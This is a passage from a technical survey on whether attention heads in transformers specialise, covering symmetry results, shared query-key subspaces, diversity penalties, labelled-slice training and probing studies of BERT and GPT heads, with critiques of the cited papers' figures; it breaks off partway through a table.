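The theorem requires that the products have the highest rank their size allows and that no two heads in a layer share a query-key product. Tran and colleagues summarise a key step as "each individual head plays its own unique role". The theorem shows that heads differ in the sense that no head's contribution can be rebuilt exactly from the others. Randomly initialised weights almost always meet its conditions, so it applies equally to an untrained layer and doesn't show that heads specialise.

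If two heads share a query-key product, they attend identically and only the sum of their value-output products matters. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to split a head in two, or move content between two such heads, without changing the layer's output. The theorem counts heads with nearly the same query-key product as distinct, but in practice they may be almost interchangeable.

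*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a single neuron in an ordinary network, except that a head's output can be remixed by any invertible matrix, whereas a neuron's can only be rescaled. So the 17th coordinate of a head's value vector has no fixed meaning, even though the head does. A linear probe that reads the whole vector is unaffected, because its weights can undo the remixing.

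Most current models use rotary position encoding, which leaves less freedom to remix queries and keys. It rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a position-dependent rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, and a remixing cancels only if it is compatible with all of these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the only remixings left are those that rotate and rescale each pair by itself. In a head of size 128, that leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The freedom to remix values and outputs is unchanged.

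They also found signs of these freedoms in trained networks. In small image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, they retrained only the first attention layer from different random starts. Averaging the weights of two such versions usually gives a higher loss than either version has, partly because head 1 in one may correspond to head 3 in the other. Matching the heads before averaging still left roughly 60 to 90% of the increase in loss. Also aligning the coordinates within each matched pair reduced it to 7–12%. Separately trained heads therefore seem to differ largely in their order and internal coordinates, the two things the theorem leaves open. Because the order is arbitrary, head 7 in one training run has no special relation to head 7 in another.

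### Separate heads can read the same directions

A head can be distinct from the others without having a subspace to itself. In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) asked how much the heads of a layer overlap in the directions they use for queries and keys. They compared query-key products because comparing the raw matrices is misleading, since rotating a head's queries and keys together changes every entry but no attention score. They also say that two heads that differ only by such a rotation could read perpendicular subspaces. This is a mistake, because the rotation doesn't change the subspace a head reads.

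In BERT-base, each head's query-key product used most of the head's 64 dimensions. But when Cordonnier and colleagues combined the twelve heads of a layer, a third of the 768 dimensions captured nearly all of the product. They concluded that the heads use shared subspaces. The combined product is a sum over heads, though, so differences between heads could partly cancel out.

Their experiments with a modified layer are better evidence. In this layer, all heads use one shared set of query and key directions, and head *i* only learns a weight $m_{ir}$ for each direction *r*:

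$$\text{score}_i = \sum_r m_{ir}\, q_r\, k_r$$

Ordinary attention is the special case in which each head gives weight 1 to its own block of directions and 0 to all others. English-to-German translation models with eight heads were trained with ordinary attention and with the general form.

| Total query/key dimensions | BLEU, separate directions | BLEU, shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
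| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

With sharing, eight heads performed almost as well using 64 directions in total as ordinary heads did using 512. Sharing performed better at every size, though the differences are small.

Cordonnier and colleagues also converted existing models trained with separate heads. They fine-tuned BERT-base on a set of language-understanding tasks, approximated its query-key products with directions shared across heads, and fine-tuned it again. Its average score fell from 83.0 to 82.5 with 384 shared directions, 81.7 with 256 and 77.6 with 128. ALBERT, which reuses a single layer's weights at every depth, lost more, falling from 85.3 to 77.9 with 384. So BERT's heads overlap a lot in how they choose tokens, but do not all use the same few directions.

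This is evidence against the idea that each head uses its own part of the hidden state, at least for queries and keys in models of that period. The heads can still attend differently because they weight the shared directions differently. The experiments didn't change the value matrices, so they don't show whether heads also extract the same content from the tokens they attend to.

### A loss or a search for each head

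If head 1 has to predict number and head 2 has to predict tense, each through its own output layer, the mixed version of the earlier example fails. Head 1 has the value 0 for both "were" and "is", and its output layer has no other input from which to predict which is plural. Separate losses give heads distinct roles in this way only if the losses require different information. Two heads with the same loss may learn the same content.

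Even then, the loss does not determine the coordinates inside a head. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies models that choose among classes or next tokens with a softmax. If two such models meet a certain condition and give exactly the same probabilities, their representations match up to an invertible linear map. The paper also constructs models whose probabilities are nearly the same but whose representations are very different, even allowing for such a map. Two heads that do about equally well on the same task may therefore organise their information differently.

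This matters when someone trains heads for one purpose and then uses them for similarity search. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden layer of a trained digit classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the output layer to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images, which measures the angle between their vectors, changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either. This means that about two in ten neighbours changed, fewer than the 28% Cain reads from the figure. A small network trained on colour photographs gave almost the same overlap.

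The matrix came from Cain rather than from training, so this shows what a model's predictions do not determine, but not how much real models vary. Still, it is a problem for methods such as Multi-Head RAG, which compare texts using the outputs of individual attention heads. The value-output product fixes a head's output only up to an invertible matrix, so the language model's behaviour does not determine whether two texts are close on that head.

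Training can remove some of this freedom. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender models that score a user and an item by the dot product of their vectors. If the training penalty applies only to the dot products, one can stretch any dimension of the user vectors and shrink the same dimension of the item vectors by the same factor without changing the recommendations. One such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. Penalising the two sets of vectors separately, as weight decay does, leaves only rotations, which don't affect cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the problem is the training objective, not the measure, and that normalising the vectors during training also removes the stretching.

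For a multi-head search, though, it matters whether the training objective scored each head separately or only the whole vector. The dot product of two whole vectors is the sum of the dot products of their heads. Rotating all the vectors in the same way preserves this sum but can change the product on each head. In the first version of the example, "were" is (1, −1) and "are" is (1, 1). They match on number, with a product of 1, and differ on tense, with a product of −1, for a total of 0. In the mixed version, they are (0, 1.414) and (1.414, 0). The total is still 0, but the product on each head is also 0, so neither head shows the match on number. Training only on the total therefore doesn't favor either version.

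### Why slices are not heads

The same problem affects slices taken after an attention layer's output matrix, because that matrix mixes the heads and cutting its output into blocks does not separate them again. In the number and tense example, if *M* is the output matrix, the first coordinate contains only number before *M* is applied and an equal mixture of number and tense afterward.

Adding the result to the hidden state makes the blocks even more arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden state, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This is exact for models that only rescale the hidden state by its overall size between layers (RMSNorm), while other kinds of normalisation need some rewriting first. After such a rotation, slice 1 holds a different mixture of information, but each attention head still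 attends to the same tokens and has the same effect on the predictions.

If an embedding model is trained only on similarities between whole vectors, its final vectors can also be rotated together without changing the loss. A probe may still find different information in different slices, as it might in any two blocks of coordinates, but those differences depend on the choice of coordinate system. Applying a training loss to each slice separately would distinguish the slices from arbitrary blocks of coordinates.

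### From separate heads to separate aspects

Even when the split into heads is meaningful, the heads may not correspond to number, tense or topic. Work on disentanglement, which tries to recover the separate factors behind a set of data, suggests that data alone may not be enough to produce this correspondence.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independent continuous factors cannot be identified from the data they generate alone. Suppose two independent factors, *u* and *v*, generate the data, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve. Either pair could have produced the same data, so no method can determine from the data alone which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this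 to any two or more independent continuous factors, for which there are always infinitely many alternatives where every new factor depends on all the old ones. For other distributions, one can reshape each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and reshape back.

They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors without labels. They found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels, and the random seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

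The theorem does not strictly cover properties that take a few distinct values, such as tense, and the experiments used images. The theorem also does not rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure a method can exploit, but only if the method has built-in assumptions that match that structure.

Later papers propose such assumptions. The strictest one in *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) is that each factor affects its own part of the data, such as a separate set of pixels, and that no factor splits further in the same way. A model that satisfies the same assumption recovers each factor as a block of coordinates, up to an invertible remixing within the block. This is the most one could ask of heads. But language often seems to violate the assumption. For example, the word "were" expresses both number and tense. The paper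 also proposes weaker assumptions that allow some overlap. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) likewise uses sparse connections between factors and data to rule out mixing.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume instead that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions, and that every combination of factor values can occur. The second condition matters when factors are correlated. For example, one can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its distances from two adjacent sides, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions satisfy the first condition, but distance and angle fail the second because some combinations lie outside the field. Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the impossibility result,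 though it relies on the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary.

These proofs apply to models that satisfy the same constraints as the data, and standard attention has no constraint that keeps each factor within one head.

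## Can training make heads capture different aspects?

Training might lead heads to specialise in different aspects of language even though the architecture does not require it. Developers can train on the task alone and let any specialisation emerge, add a penalty for heads that resemble each other, or use labels for the properties they want particular heads to capture. A penalty can make heads differ geometrically, but only labels refer to properties of language, and developers still need to check whether each head captures the property it was trained on.

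### Training on the task alone

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study an attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of tokens. One token, at a random position, is a signal plus noise, and the layer has to output that token. The others are pure noise. The signal is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, with weights that change from one sequence to the next.

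Each head scores every token with one learned vector and averages the tokens using softmax weights. The layer outputs the plain average of its heads. It has no value or output matrices, so the heads can differ only in which tokens they attend to.

In the simplest case, the signal has two directions. One always has the same weight, while the other flips its sign at random. If the vectors have a large number of entries, *D*, training goes through three stages:

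1. All the heads turn towards the constant direction. The flipping direction averages out to zero, so it has no effect yet. This stage takes about the same time whatever *D* is.
2. The heads stay together. Heads with the same alignment get the same updates, so they can separate only through small random differences in their starting weights or training batches. These differences need a time proportional to log *D* to become noticeable. With *D* = 10,000, the heads began to separate about ten times later than they found the constant direction.
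3. The heads split along the flipping direction, some to the plus side and some to the minus side.

With more directions, the heads split along one at a time, starting with the direction whose weight varies most.

These heads specialise in combinations of directions rather than single directions. With three varying directions and eight heads, they tend towards the eight possible combinations of plus and minus. If the directions stood for number and tense, one head would capture plural present and another plural past, but no head would capture number alone.

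The model also shows why redundant heads are hard to remove. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it matches nothing. Suppose a sequence has four tokens. Before normalisation, head 1 gives the relevant token a weight of 100 and each of the others 1, while head 2 gives all four a weight of 1. After normalisation, the relevant token gets 0.97 from head 1 and 0.25 from head 2, for an average of 0.61. The other 39% of the output is noise. Giving head 2 a small fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because it may be the head that matches the next sequence.

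Sagitova and colleagues prove that if the signal can point in opposite directions, ordinary softmax heads always leave some error, however strong the signal. They propose a different normalisation, Bayes-softmax, which adds up the raw weights of all the heads before dividing by the total. In the example, the relevant token then gets a weight of 101/107, or 0.94. If there are only a few possible signals, one head for each is enough to reach the lowest possible error.

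Bayes-softmax also makes heads tend to align with single directions instead of combinations. When the signal was an image of a handwritten digit, each ordinary softmax head learned a blend of digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned separate, recognisable digits. So a detail of the architecture can determine whether heads trained on the same data and task match the underlying factors or mix them.

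A language model has many layers, and its value and output matrices could filter out some of the noise from a mismatched head. The harm from redundancy also depends on the task. In related models of in-context regression, where a layer infers a numerical rule from examples in its input, surplus heads do almost no harm.

Measurements of redundancy in real models also need care. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates the mutual information between pairs of heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT, which is how much one head's output reveals about the other's. The estimates were between about 5.4 and 6.2 in GPT-2 and almost exactly 6.215 for nearly every pair in BERT, which the paper interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, and a simple estimate from 500 samples would give this value for any two heads whose outputs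 never repeat, even if the heads were unrelated. The BERT result may therefore reflect the sample size.

### Penalising heads that attend to the same words

Lin and colleagues noticed in 2017 that the heads of their sentence embedding could all end up weighting the words in the same way. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$P = \lVert AA^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here *A* is the matrix of attention weights, with one row per head. Each entry of $AA^\top$ is the dot product of two rows, so it measures how much two heads overlap. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $AA^\top - I$, where *I* is the identity matrix. It is zero when the dot product of each row with itself is 1 and with every other row is 0.

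Suppose two heads read a three-word sentence and both put most of their weight on the first word:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0.66 \\ 0.66 & 0.66 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting *I* leaves −0.34 on the diagonal and 0.66 elsewhere, so *P* = 2 × 0.34² + 2 × 0.66² = 1.10. If the second head instead puts most of its weight on the second word, its row becomes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the overlap between the heads falls to 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.17. The penalty is then 2 × 0.34² + 2 × 0.17² = 0.29. It reaches zero only if each head puts all its weight on one word and the two words are different.

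The penalty therefore encourages heads to concentrate their weight on a few words as well as to differ from each other. Two heads that both spread their weight evenly over the three words have a penalty of 1.11, about the same as in the first case. This is a drawback for an aspect such as style, which may depend on the whole sentence. The penalty also discourages two heads from reading different properties of the same word. Lin's heads could not have done that anyway because they had no projections of their own, but with separate projections, a head that read number and a head that read tense might both need to attend to "were".

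With the penalty, accuracy rose from 61.74% to 64.21% at predicting the star rating of Yelp reviews and from 79.27% to 80.45% at predicting the age group of Twitter users. Each gain is just under 50 more test items classified correctly. Without the penalty, the 30-head model did no better on Yelp than a plain LSTM with max pooling, which reached 61.99%. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty made no clear difference. SNLI's sentences are mostly shorter than 30 words. In a 10-word sentence, 30 heads cannot each focus on a different word, so the penalty is at least 20 however their attention is distributed.

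Lin and colleagues also plotted the attention of six heads on one tweet. Without the penalty, many heads concentrated on "it", while with the penalty they varied more and together put more weight on the words "mail-replies spam". However, the gain in accuracy could have come from the sharper focus rather than the greater variety. The experiments also did not test whether any head responded to one aspect of meaning across many sentences.

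### Penalising similar vectors

Attention heads in a transformer can differ in what they read as well as where they look. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, tried three penalties on translation models, each acting on a different part of the head. The subspace term compares the heads' value vectors, the position term compares their attention weights, and the output term compares their results after averaging. For the value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_H$ of *H* heads, training tries to increase

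$$D = -\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The output term has the same form. The position term replaces the cosine with the overlap between two heads' attention weights, added up over all the tokens in the sentence.

| Penalty, applied in the encoder | Chinese–English BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 24.13 |
| Subspace | 24.64 |
| Position | 24.42 |
| Output | 24.78 |
| Subspace and output | 24.73 |
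| All three | 24.60 |

Each penalty helped on its own, but combining them gave no further gain. Applying the output penalty throughout the model raised the score to 24.85. On English-to-German translation, it raised the score from 27.64 to 28.51, about what a model twice as wide scored without the penalty.

The paper's measurements suggest that these gains did not come from removing overlap between the heads. Li and colleagues report $e^D$, which has a maximum of 1. The sum for *D* includes each head paired with itself, where the cosine is always 1, so eight heads with perpendicular vectors give a *D* of −8/64 = −0.125 and an $e^D$ of 0.882. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.882 for its value vectors and 0.881 for its outputs, so the average cosine between different heads was already about zero, as expected for random vectors.

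The penalties raised these scores to 0.999 and 0.997, which correspond to an average cosine of about −0.14 between different heads. Li and colleagues describe the resulting outputs as almost perpendicular, but this average is close to −1/7, the lowest possible value for eight vectors. At that minimum, the eight vectors, scaled to length 1, sum to zero, so the directions of any seven determine the eighth. With only two heads, the optimum would be for one to output the exact negative of the other, and both would then carry identical information. Because the coordinates inside each head are arbitrary, a model can change these cosines without changing its behaviour.

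The position term has a different problem, which is that it favours spread-out attention. In a 24-token sentence, eight heads that each concentrate on a different token score $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, while eight identical heads that spread their attention evenly score $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Li and colleagues measured 0.007 in the model without penalties and concluded that almost all its heads attend to the same positions. That doesn't follow, since a low score can also come from long sentences and sharply focused heads. The rise to 0.219 under the position penalty may mean only that attention became more even. Lin's penalty avoids this problem by pushing each head's overlap with itself towards 1.

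Other designs fix some of these problems. *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) penalises heads only when their weight matrices or output vectors are closer than a chosen threshold, so there is no reward for moving them further apart. In *ReMatch*, a method for searching text and images, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) penalise the squared cosines between several embeddings of the same input. This penalises an exact negative as much as an exact copy, and the penalty is lowest when the embeddings are perpendicular. The stated aim is for the embeddings to carry information that does not overlap, but perpendicular embeddings can still carry the same information. For example, if one head outputs (tense, 0) and another outputs (0, tense), their vectors are always perpendicular, but both contain only tense.

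### Heads that interact without duplicating each other

Training heads to differ could also do harm if the heads work together. *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026) treats each head as a player whose choice of weights affects a shared loss. Ordinary training can stop where no small change to a single head would improve the loss, even though changing several heads together could. The loss also has no separate penalty for duplicating another head.

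Their measure of coupling between heads *i* and *j* is a product of two cosines:

$$G_{ij} = \cos\big(W_O^{(i)}, W_O^{(j)}\big)\,\cos(g_i, g_j)$$

The first compares the heads' output matrices, and the second compares the training signals, $g_i$ and $g_j$, that reach the heads from the loss. Coupling is high when two heads write in similar directions and training pushes them in similar ways. This differs from redundancy, which means that the heads' outputs contain the same information. A head that tracks the subject and a head that tracks the object might be strongly coupled because the model needs both, even though their outputs contain different information.

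Chakrabarti and Balachundar fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with extra losses on the heads of one late layer. One loss, adapted from the image-learning method Barlow Twins, gives more weight to weakly coupled pairs of heads. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, scores on tests of hallucination (producing false or unsupported statements) improved by 8.0% on average, and scores on knowledge tests fell by 0.1%. In the same set-up, Li's output penalty improved the hallucination scores by 1.5% and lowered the knowledge scores by 0.6%. When they reversed the weighting to favour strongly coupled pairs, the hallucination scores worsened by 2.1% and the knowledge scores by 1.8%. They attribute this to pushing apart heads with complementary roles, such as tracking subjects and objects, but do not describe how they identified those roles.

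The distinction between coupling and redundancy is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In the published settings, an uncoupled pair gets only about 5% more weight than a strongly coupled one. Reversing such a small difference probably wouldn't matter much, unless the reversed version used a steeper weighting.

When applied between heads, the Barlow Twins loss rewards duplication as well as decorrelation. For each pair of heads, it computes the correlation between every coordinate of one and every coordinate of the other, with a target of 1 for matching coordinates and 0 for all other pairs. Two coordinates that correlate perfectly are the same apart from scale and offset, so heads that fully met the target would be copies of each other. This makes sense in the original method, which compares two altered versions of one image and is meant to produce the same representation for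 both.

Chakrabarti and Balachundar defend this target by arguing that if the target were zero for all correlations, rotating the heads' coordinates could hide the information they share. They report that training with the zero target gave 3 to 5% worse results on hallucination and left heads with rotated versions of similar subspaces. But if one head is a linear function of another, rotation cannot remove all the correlation between them. The worse results may be real, but they need another explanation.

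### Training slices on named aspects

None of these penalties refers to tense, topic or any other property of a text. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, instead assign parts of a sentence embedding to aspects of meaning in advance. They start from SBERT, a model that turns each sentence into one vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Their version, S³BERT, reserves 15 slices of 16 coordinates each for particular aspects and leaves the remaining 144 of the embedding's 384 coordinates for everything else.

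The labels come from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which draws the meaning of a sentence as a graph of concepts and the relations between them. A parser produced graphs for 1.5 million pairs of sentences, and separate metrics scored how alike the graphs in each pair were in their negation, their quantifiers ("two", "all") and so on. Two losses then trained the last two layers of the model:

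1. A decomposition loss compares each slice with its own metric. For the negation slice, the cosine similarity between two sentences, after a learned rescaling, should match the similarity of their negation in the graphs.
2. A consistency loss keeps the similarity between whole embeddings close to that of the original SBERT.

Training each slice with its own loss assigns it a particular aspect, which a slice of an ordinary embedding lacks. Opitz and Frank tested the trained slices on 2,500 new sentence pairs, using the rank correlation (times 100) between vector similarity and the AMR metric. They compared the slices with the whole original embedding, 16 of its coordinates picked at random, and coordinates that an optimiser had matched to each aspect.

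| Aspect | Whole SBERT embedding | Random coordinates | Matched coordinates | Trained slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 76.7 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 40.8 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | −1.1 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |
| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

For concepts, the trained slice scores 74.0, but a slice of random coordinates already scores 64.5. The gains for named entities, negation and quantifiers are much more convincing, because neither the whole embedding nor the best-matched coordinates captured them. SBERT may still have had information about negation that was spread over many coordinates or had little influence on the cosine.

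S³BERT needed the consistency loss to match SBERT on STSb, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. SBERT's correlation with the ratings was 83.1 and S³BERT's was 83.7, but S³BERT's fell to 51.7 without the consistency loss. The fifteen aspects of meaning evidently leave out much of what makes two sentences similar, so the model also needs space in its embedding for the rest.

The slices can help explain individual scores. For "The man likes cheese" and "the man doesn't like cheese", the concept slices are very similar, while the negation slices have a similarity of −0.30. But these results do not show that the negation slice specialises in negation, because the decomposition loss rewards it for tracking negation without penalising it for tracking other things. On STSb, the negation slice's similarities have a correlation of 61.9 with the overall similarity of the sentences,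 compared with 88.3 for the concept slice. A proper test would compare every slice with every metric, to see whether the negation slice predicts negation better than it predicts quantifiers, and better than the quantifier slice predicts negation.

### When syntax labels leave less syntax

Labels can even have the opposite of their intended effect if they enter the model in the wrong place. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, trained models to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They wanted the models to use syntax, which helps determine, for example, what a "not" applies to. A parser labelled each word in the training data with its dependency relation, such as subject, determiner or adverbial modifier.

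One version used these labels only when pooling the words into a sentence vector. The weight of word *j* was

$$a_j = \text{softmax}_j\,(w \cdot h_j + b_{r_j})$$

where $h_j$ is the word's hidden state, *w* is a learned scoring vector, and $b_{r_j}$ is a learned number for the word's relation $r_j$. The model could thus learn to give more weight to all adverbial modifiers, for instance. After training, the labels were no longer available and the model dropped the *b* term.

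Another version used contrastive losses, which pull together the vectors of items with the same label and push apart those with different labels. One loss grouped words by dependency relation, and another grouped them by the sentiment of the review they came from. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez then froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict the dependency relation of each word in English hotel reviews from the word's hidden state.

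| Use of relation labels in training | Probe accuracy, all relations | Negation words | Determiners | Sentiment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.462 | 0.079 | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| Pooling only | 0.298 | 0.000 | 0.930 | 0.774 |
| Contrastive losses only | 0.917 | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.904 | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.804 |

The model that received syntax labels during pooling had less recoverable syntax in its hidden states than the model that received none. About 60% of the probe's correct answers for the model with labels were determiners ("the", "a"), which are easy to recognise from the word itself.

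Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez explain this as a shortcut. The pooling step received the correct relation for every word, so the hidden states did not need to represent it. Training for sentiment could then overwrite some of the syntax the model had already learned. The explanation is plausible, but they used a single random seed, and they inferred the loss of earlier knowledge without probing the model before fine-tuning. The model could not take this shortcut with the contrastive loss, which it could reduce only by making the hidden states reflect the relations.

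Encoding more syntax did not necessarily improve sentiment predictions. The model trained with contrastive losses alone had twice the baseline's probe accuracy but the same F1 score. Using both methods gave a higher score, but F1 is noisy here. Four versions of that model, trained on different encodings of the parse trees, scored between 0.761 and 0.812, even though the encodings differ only in information that its losses don't use. So training with labels can add syntax to the hidden states without the classifier using it much.

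The same study also trained a model with two separate heads on a shared encoder, one for sentiment and one for dependency parsing. Training each head on its own task is the most direct way to give heads named roles, but this model beat the baseline on only 6 of 11 datasets, while the model that combined pooling labels with contrastive losses beat it on 10. The parsing loss forces the parsing head to extract syntax, but the sentiment head can use syntax too, because both heads read the same hidden states. Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez did not probe this model. Finding out whether its heads divide syntax from sentiment would require testing each head for both.

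## What can be read out of each head?

Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez used a probe to look for syntax in whole hidden states. Researchers can probe the heads of a model in the same way, one at a time:

1. Freeze the model.
2. Run it on labelled texts and save the output of each head. For an attention head, this is usually the weighted average of the values, before the output matrix mixes the heads.
3. For every combination of head and property, train the same kind of classifier to predict the property from that head's output.
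4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on new texts and enter it in a table with one row per head and one column per property.

For BERT-base and ten properties, this takes 1,440 probes. The table might look like this (the numbers are invented, and guessing gives 50%):

| Head | Number | Tense | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 55 | 53 |
| 2 | 56 | 90 | 88 |
| 3 | 54 | 91 | 89 |
| 4 | 52 | 51 | 52 |

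Head 1 specialises in number, because its score for number is high compared with both its scores for other features (the rest of its row) and the other heads' scores for number (the rest of the column). If head 2 also scored 94 for number, head 1 would still carry little information about other features, but it would no longer be the number head.

Heads 2 and 3 look redundant because their probes score equally, but the two probes could be right about different texts. Training a single probe on both heads' outputs would test this. If it does no better than either probe alone, the heads probably carry the same information about the probed property.

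Head 4 may encode something nobody tested for, or it may encode one of these properties in a form that a simple probe cannot detect. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Showing that requires an experiment that removes the information.

### Ten properties in seven models

*Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020) probed every attention head of GPT, GPT-2, two sizes of BERT and three sizes of ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words. The smallest model has 48 heads and the largest have 384, and each head outputs 64 numbers. The probes were logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, trained on 100,000 sentences and tested on 10,000 for each of ten properties.

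Two of the properties are superficial: sentence length, in six ranges, and which of 1,000 words the sentence contains. Five are grammatical: the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of top-level phrases, the tense of the main verb, and the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The other three are whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, replaced a noun or verb, or reversed the order of two clauses.

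Jo and Myaeng read each head's output at only one token per sentence, which was the last token for the GPT models and a special token at the start for BERT and ELECTRA. The probes therefore test only the information in the head's output at that token. A head that links objects to their verbs might do so only at the object tokens, in which case the probes would miss it.

The results are shown as heat maps in which each row is a layer and brighter squares mark more accurate heads. Heads in the lower layers did best on length and tree depth, heads in the middle layers on subject number and clause order, and heads in the upper layers on swapped and replaced words. For subject number and clause order, only a few heads stood out in BERT, while the GPT models had more good heads. The two smaller ELECTRA models resembled each other, but ELECTRA-large had its best heads in the lower layers for almost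 every property.

Most of these differences are between layers, and probing whole layers could have revealed them too. The main heat maps also sort the heads within each layer by accuracy, separately for each property, so the leftmost square may be a different head in each map. The maps show how many heads in a layer do well on each property, but not whether the same heads do well on all of them. An appendix has unsorted versions.

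Jo and Myaeng then picked the twelve best heads in BERT-base for each property, joined their outputs, and trained a new probe on the result. They compared this probe with probes on the hidden states of the last layer and of whichever layer did best.

| Property (number of classes) | Last layer | Best layer | Top 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (6) | 58.0 | 87.8 | 95.0 |
| Word content (1,000) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 73.1 |
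| Tree depth (8) | 29.8 | 31.7 | 38.3 |
| Top-level phrases (20) | 69.8 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Swapped words (2) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| Tense (2) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Subject number (2) | 82.0 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Object number (2) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 83.4 |
| Replaced word (2) | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Clause order (2) | 65.5 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

The selected heads performed best on every property. Their combined output has 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, the same as a hidden state, so the gain does not come from a longer input vector. Jo and Myaeng also chose the heads by their accuracy on validation data rather than on the test sentences, which avoids the most obvious way of inflating their scores.

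But the twelve heads can come from any of the twelve layers, while a hidden state comes from just one. If different layers make different information easy to read, heads picked at random from several layers could still beat a single hidden state. Jo and Myaeng also read the heads before the model mixed their outputs and added them to everything already in the hidden state. Those steps may have made some information harder for a linear probe to find in the hidden state.

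Two further probes would separate these explanations. One would use all twelve heads of a single layer, which would match the selected heads in size without mixing layers. The other would use one randomly chosen head from each layer. Without these comparisons, the table shows that attention outputs across the network contain a lot of readable information, but not that the chosen heads specialise. In GPT, the selected heads do not even beat the best single layer on sentence length (96.2% against 96.4%).

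Choosing heads this way can still be useful. When Jo and Myaeng fine-tuned BERT-large with the selected heads as input to the final classifier, its accuracy at recognising paraphrases rose from 84.6% to 87.7%, although it did slightly worse at rating how similar two sentences are.

Jo and Myaeng also tested whether some heads specialise in syntax and others in meaning. For each head, they averaged its accuracy on three properties they called syntactic and, separately, on five they called semantic. Heads with high syntactic scores also had high semantic scores, in a roughly linear relationship, and they concluded that individual heads handle both kinds of information in a balanced way.

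That counts against the idea of syntax heads and meaning heads, but the averages could hide heads that specialize more narrowly. In the invented table above, head 1 would get an unremarkable average for grammar because its 94 for number is offset by a 55 for tense. The grouping is also doubtful, because it puts subject number and clause order in the semantic group and swapped words in the syntactic group, while the paper's discussion of the heat maps does the reverse. And if some heads gather more information of every kind at the token the probes read, the two averages will rise and fall together however the properties are grouped. To find specialized heads, one would first have to subtract each head's general level and each property's general difficulty from the scores.

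### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Researchers can also test an attention head without training a classifier. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated the word a head attends to most as the head's prediction. If a head tracks direct objects, its prediction for "ball" in "she threw the red ball" should be "threw". They tested all 144 heads of BERT-base on parsed newspaper text and recorded the best head for each grammatical relation.

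Many relations have a typical distance. An adjective, for example, usually comes just before its noun. The baseline therefore picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best for the relation. In the table, 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" → noun) | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
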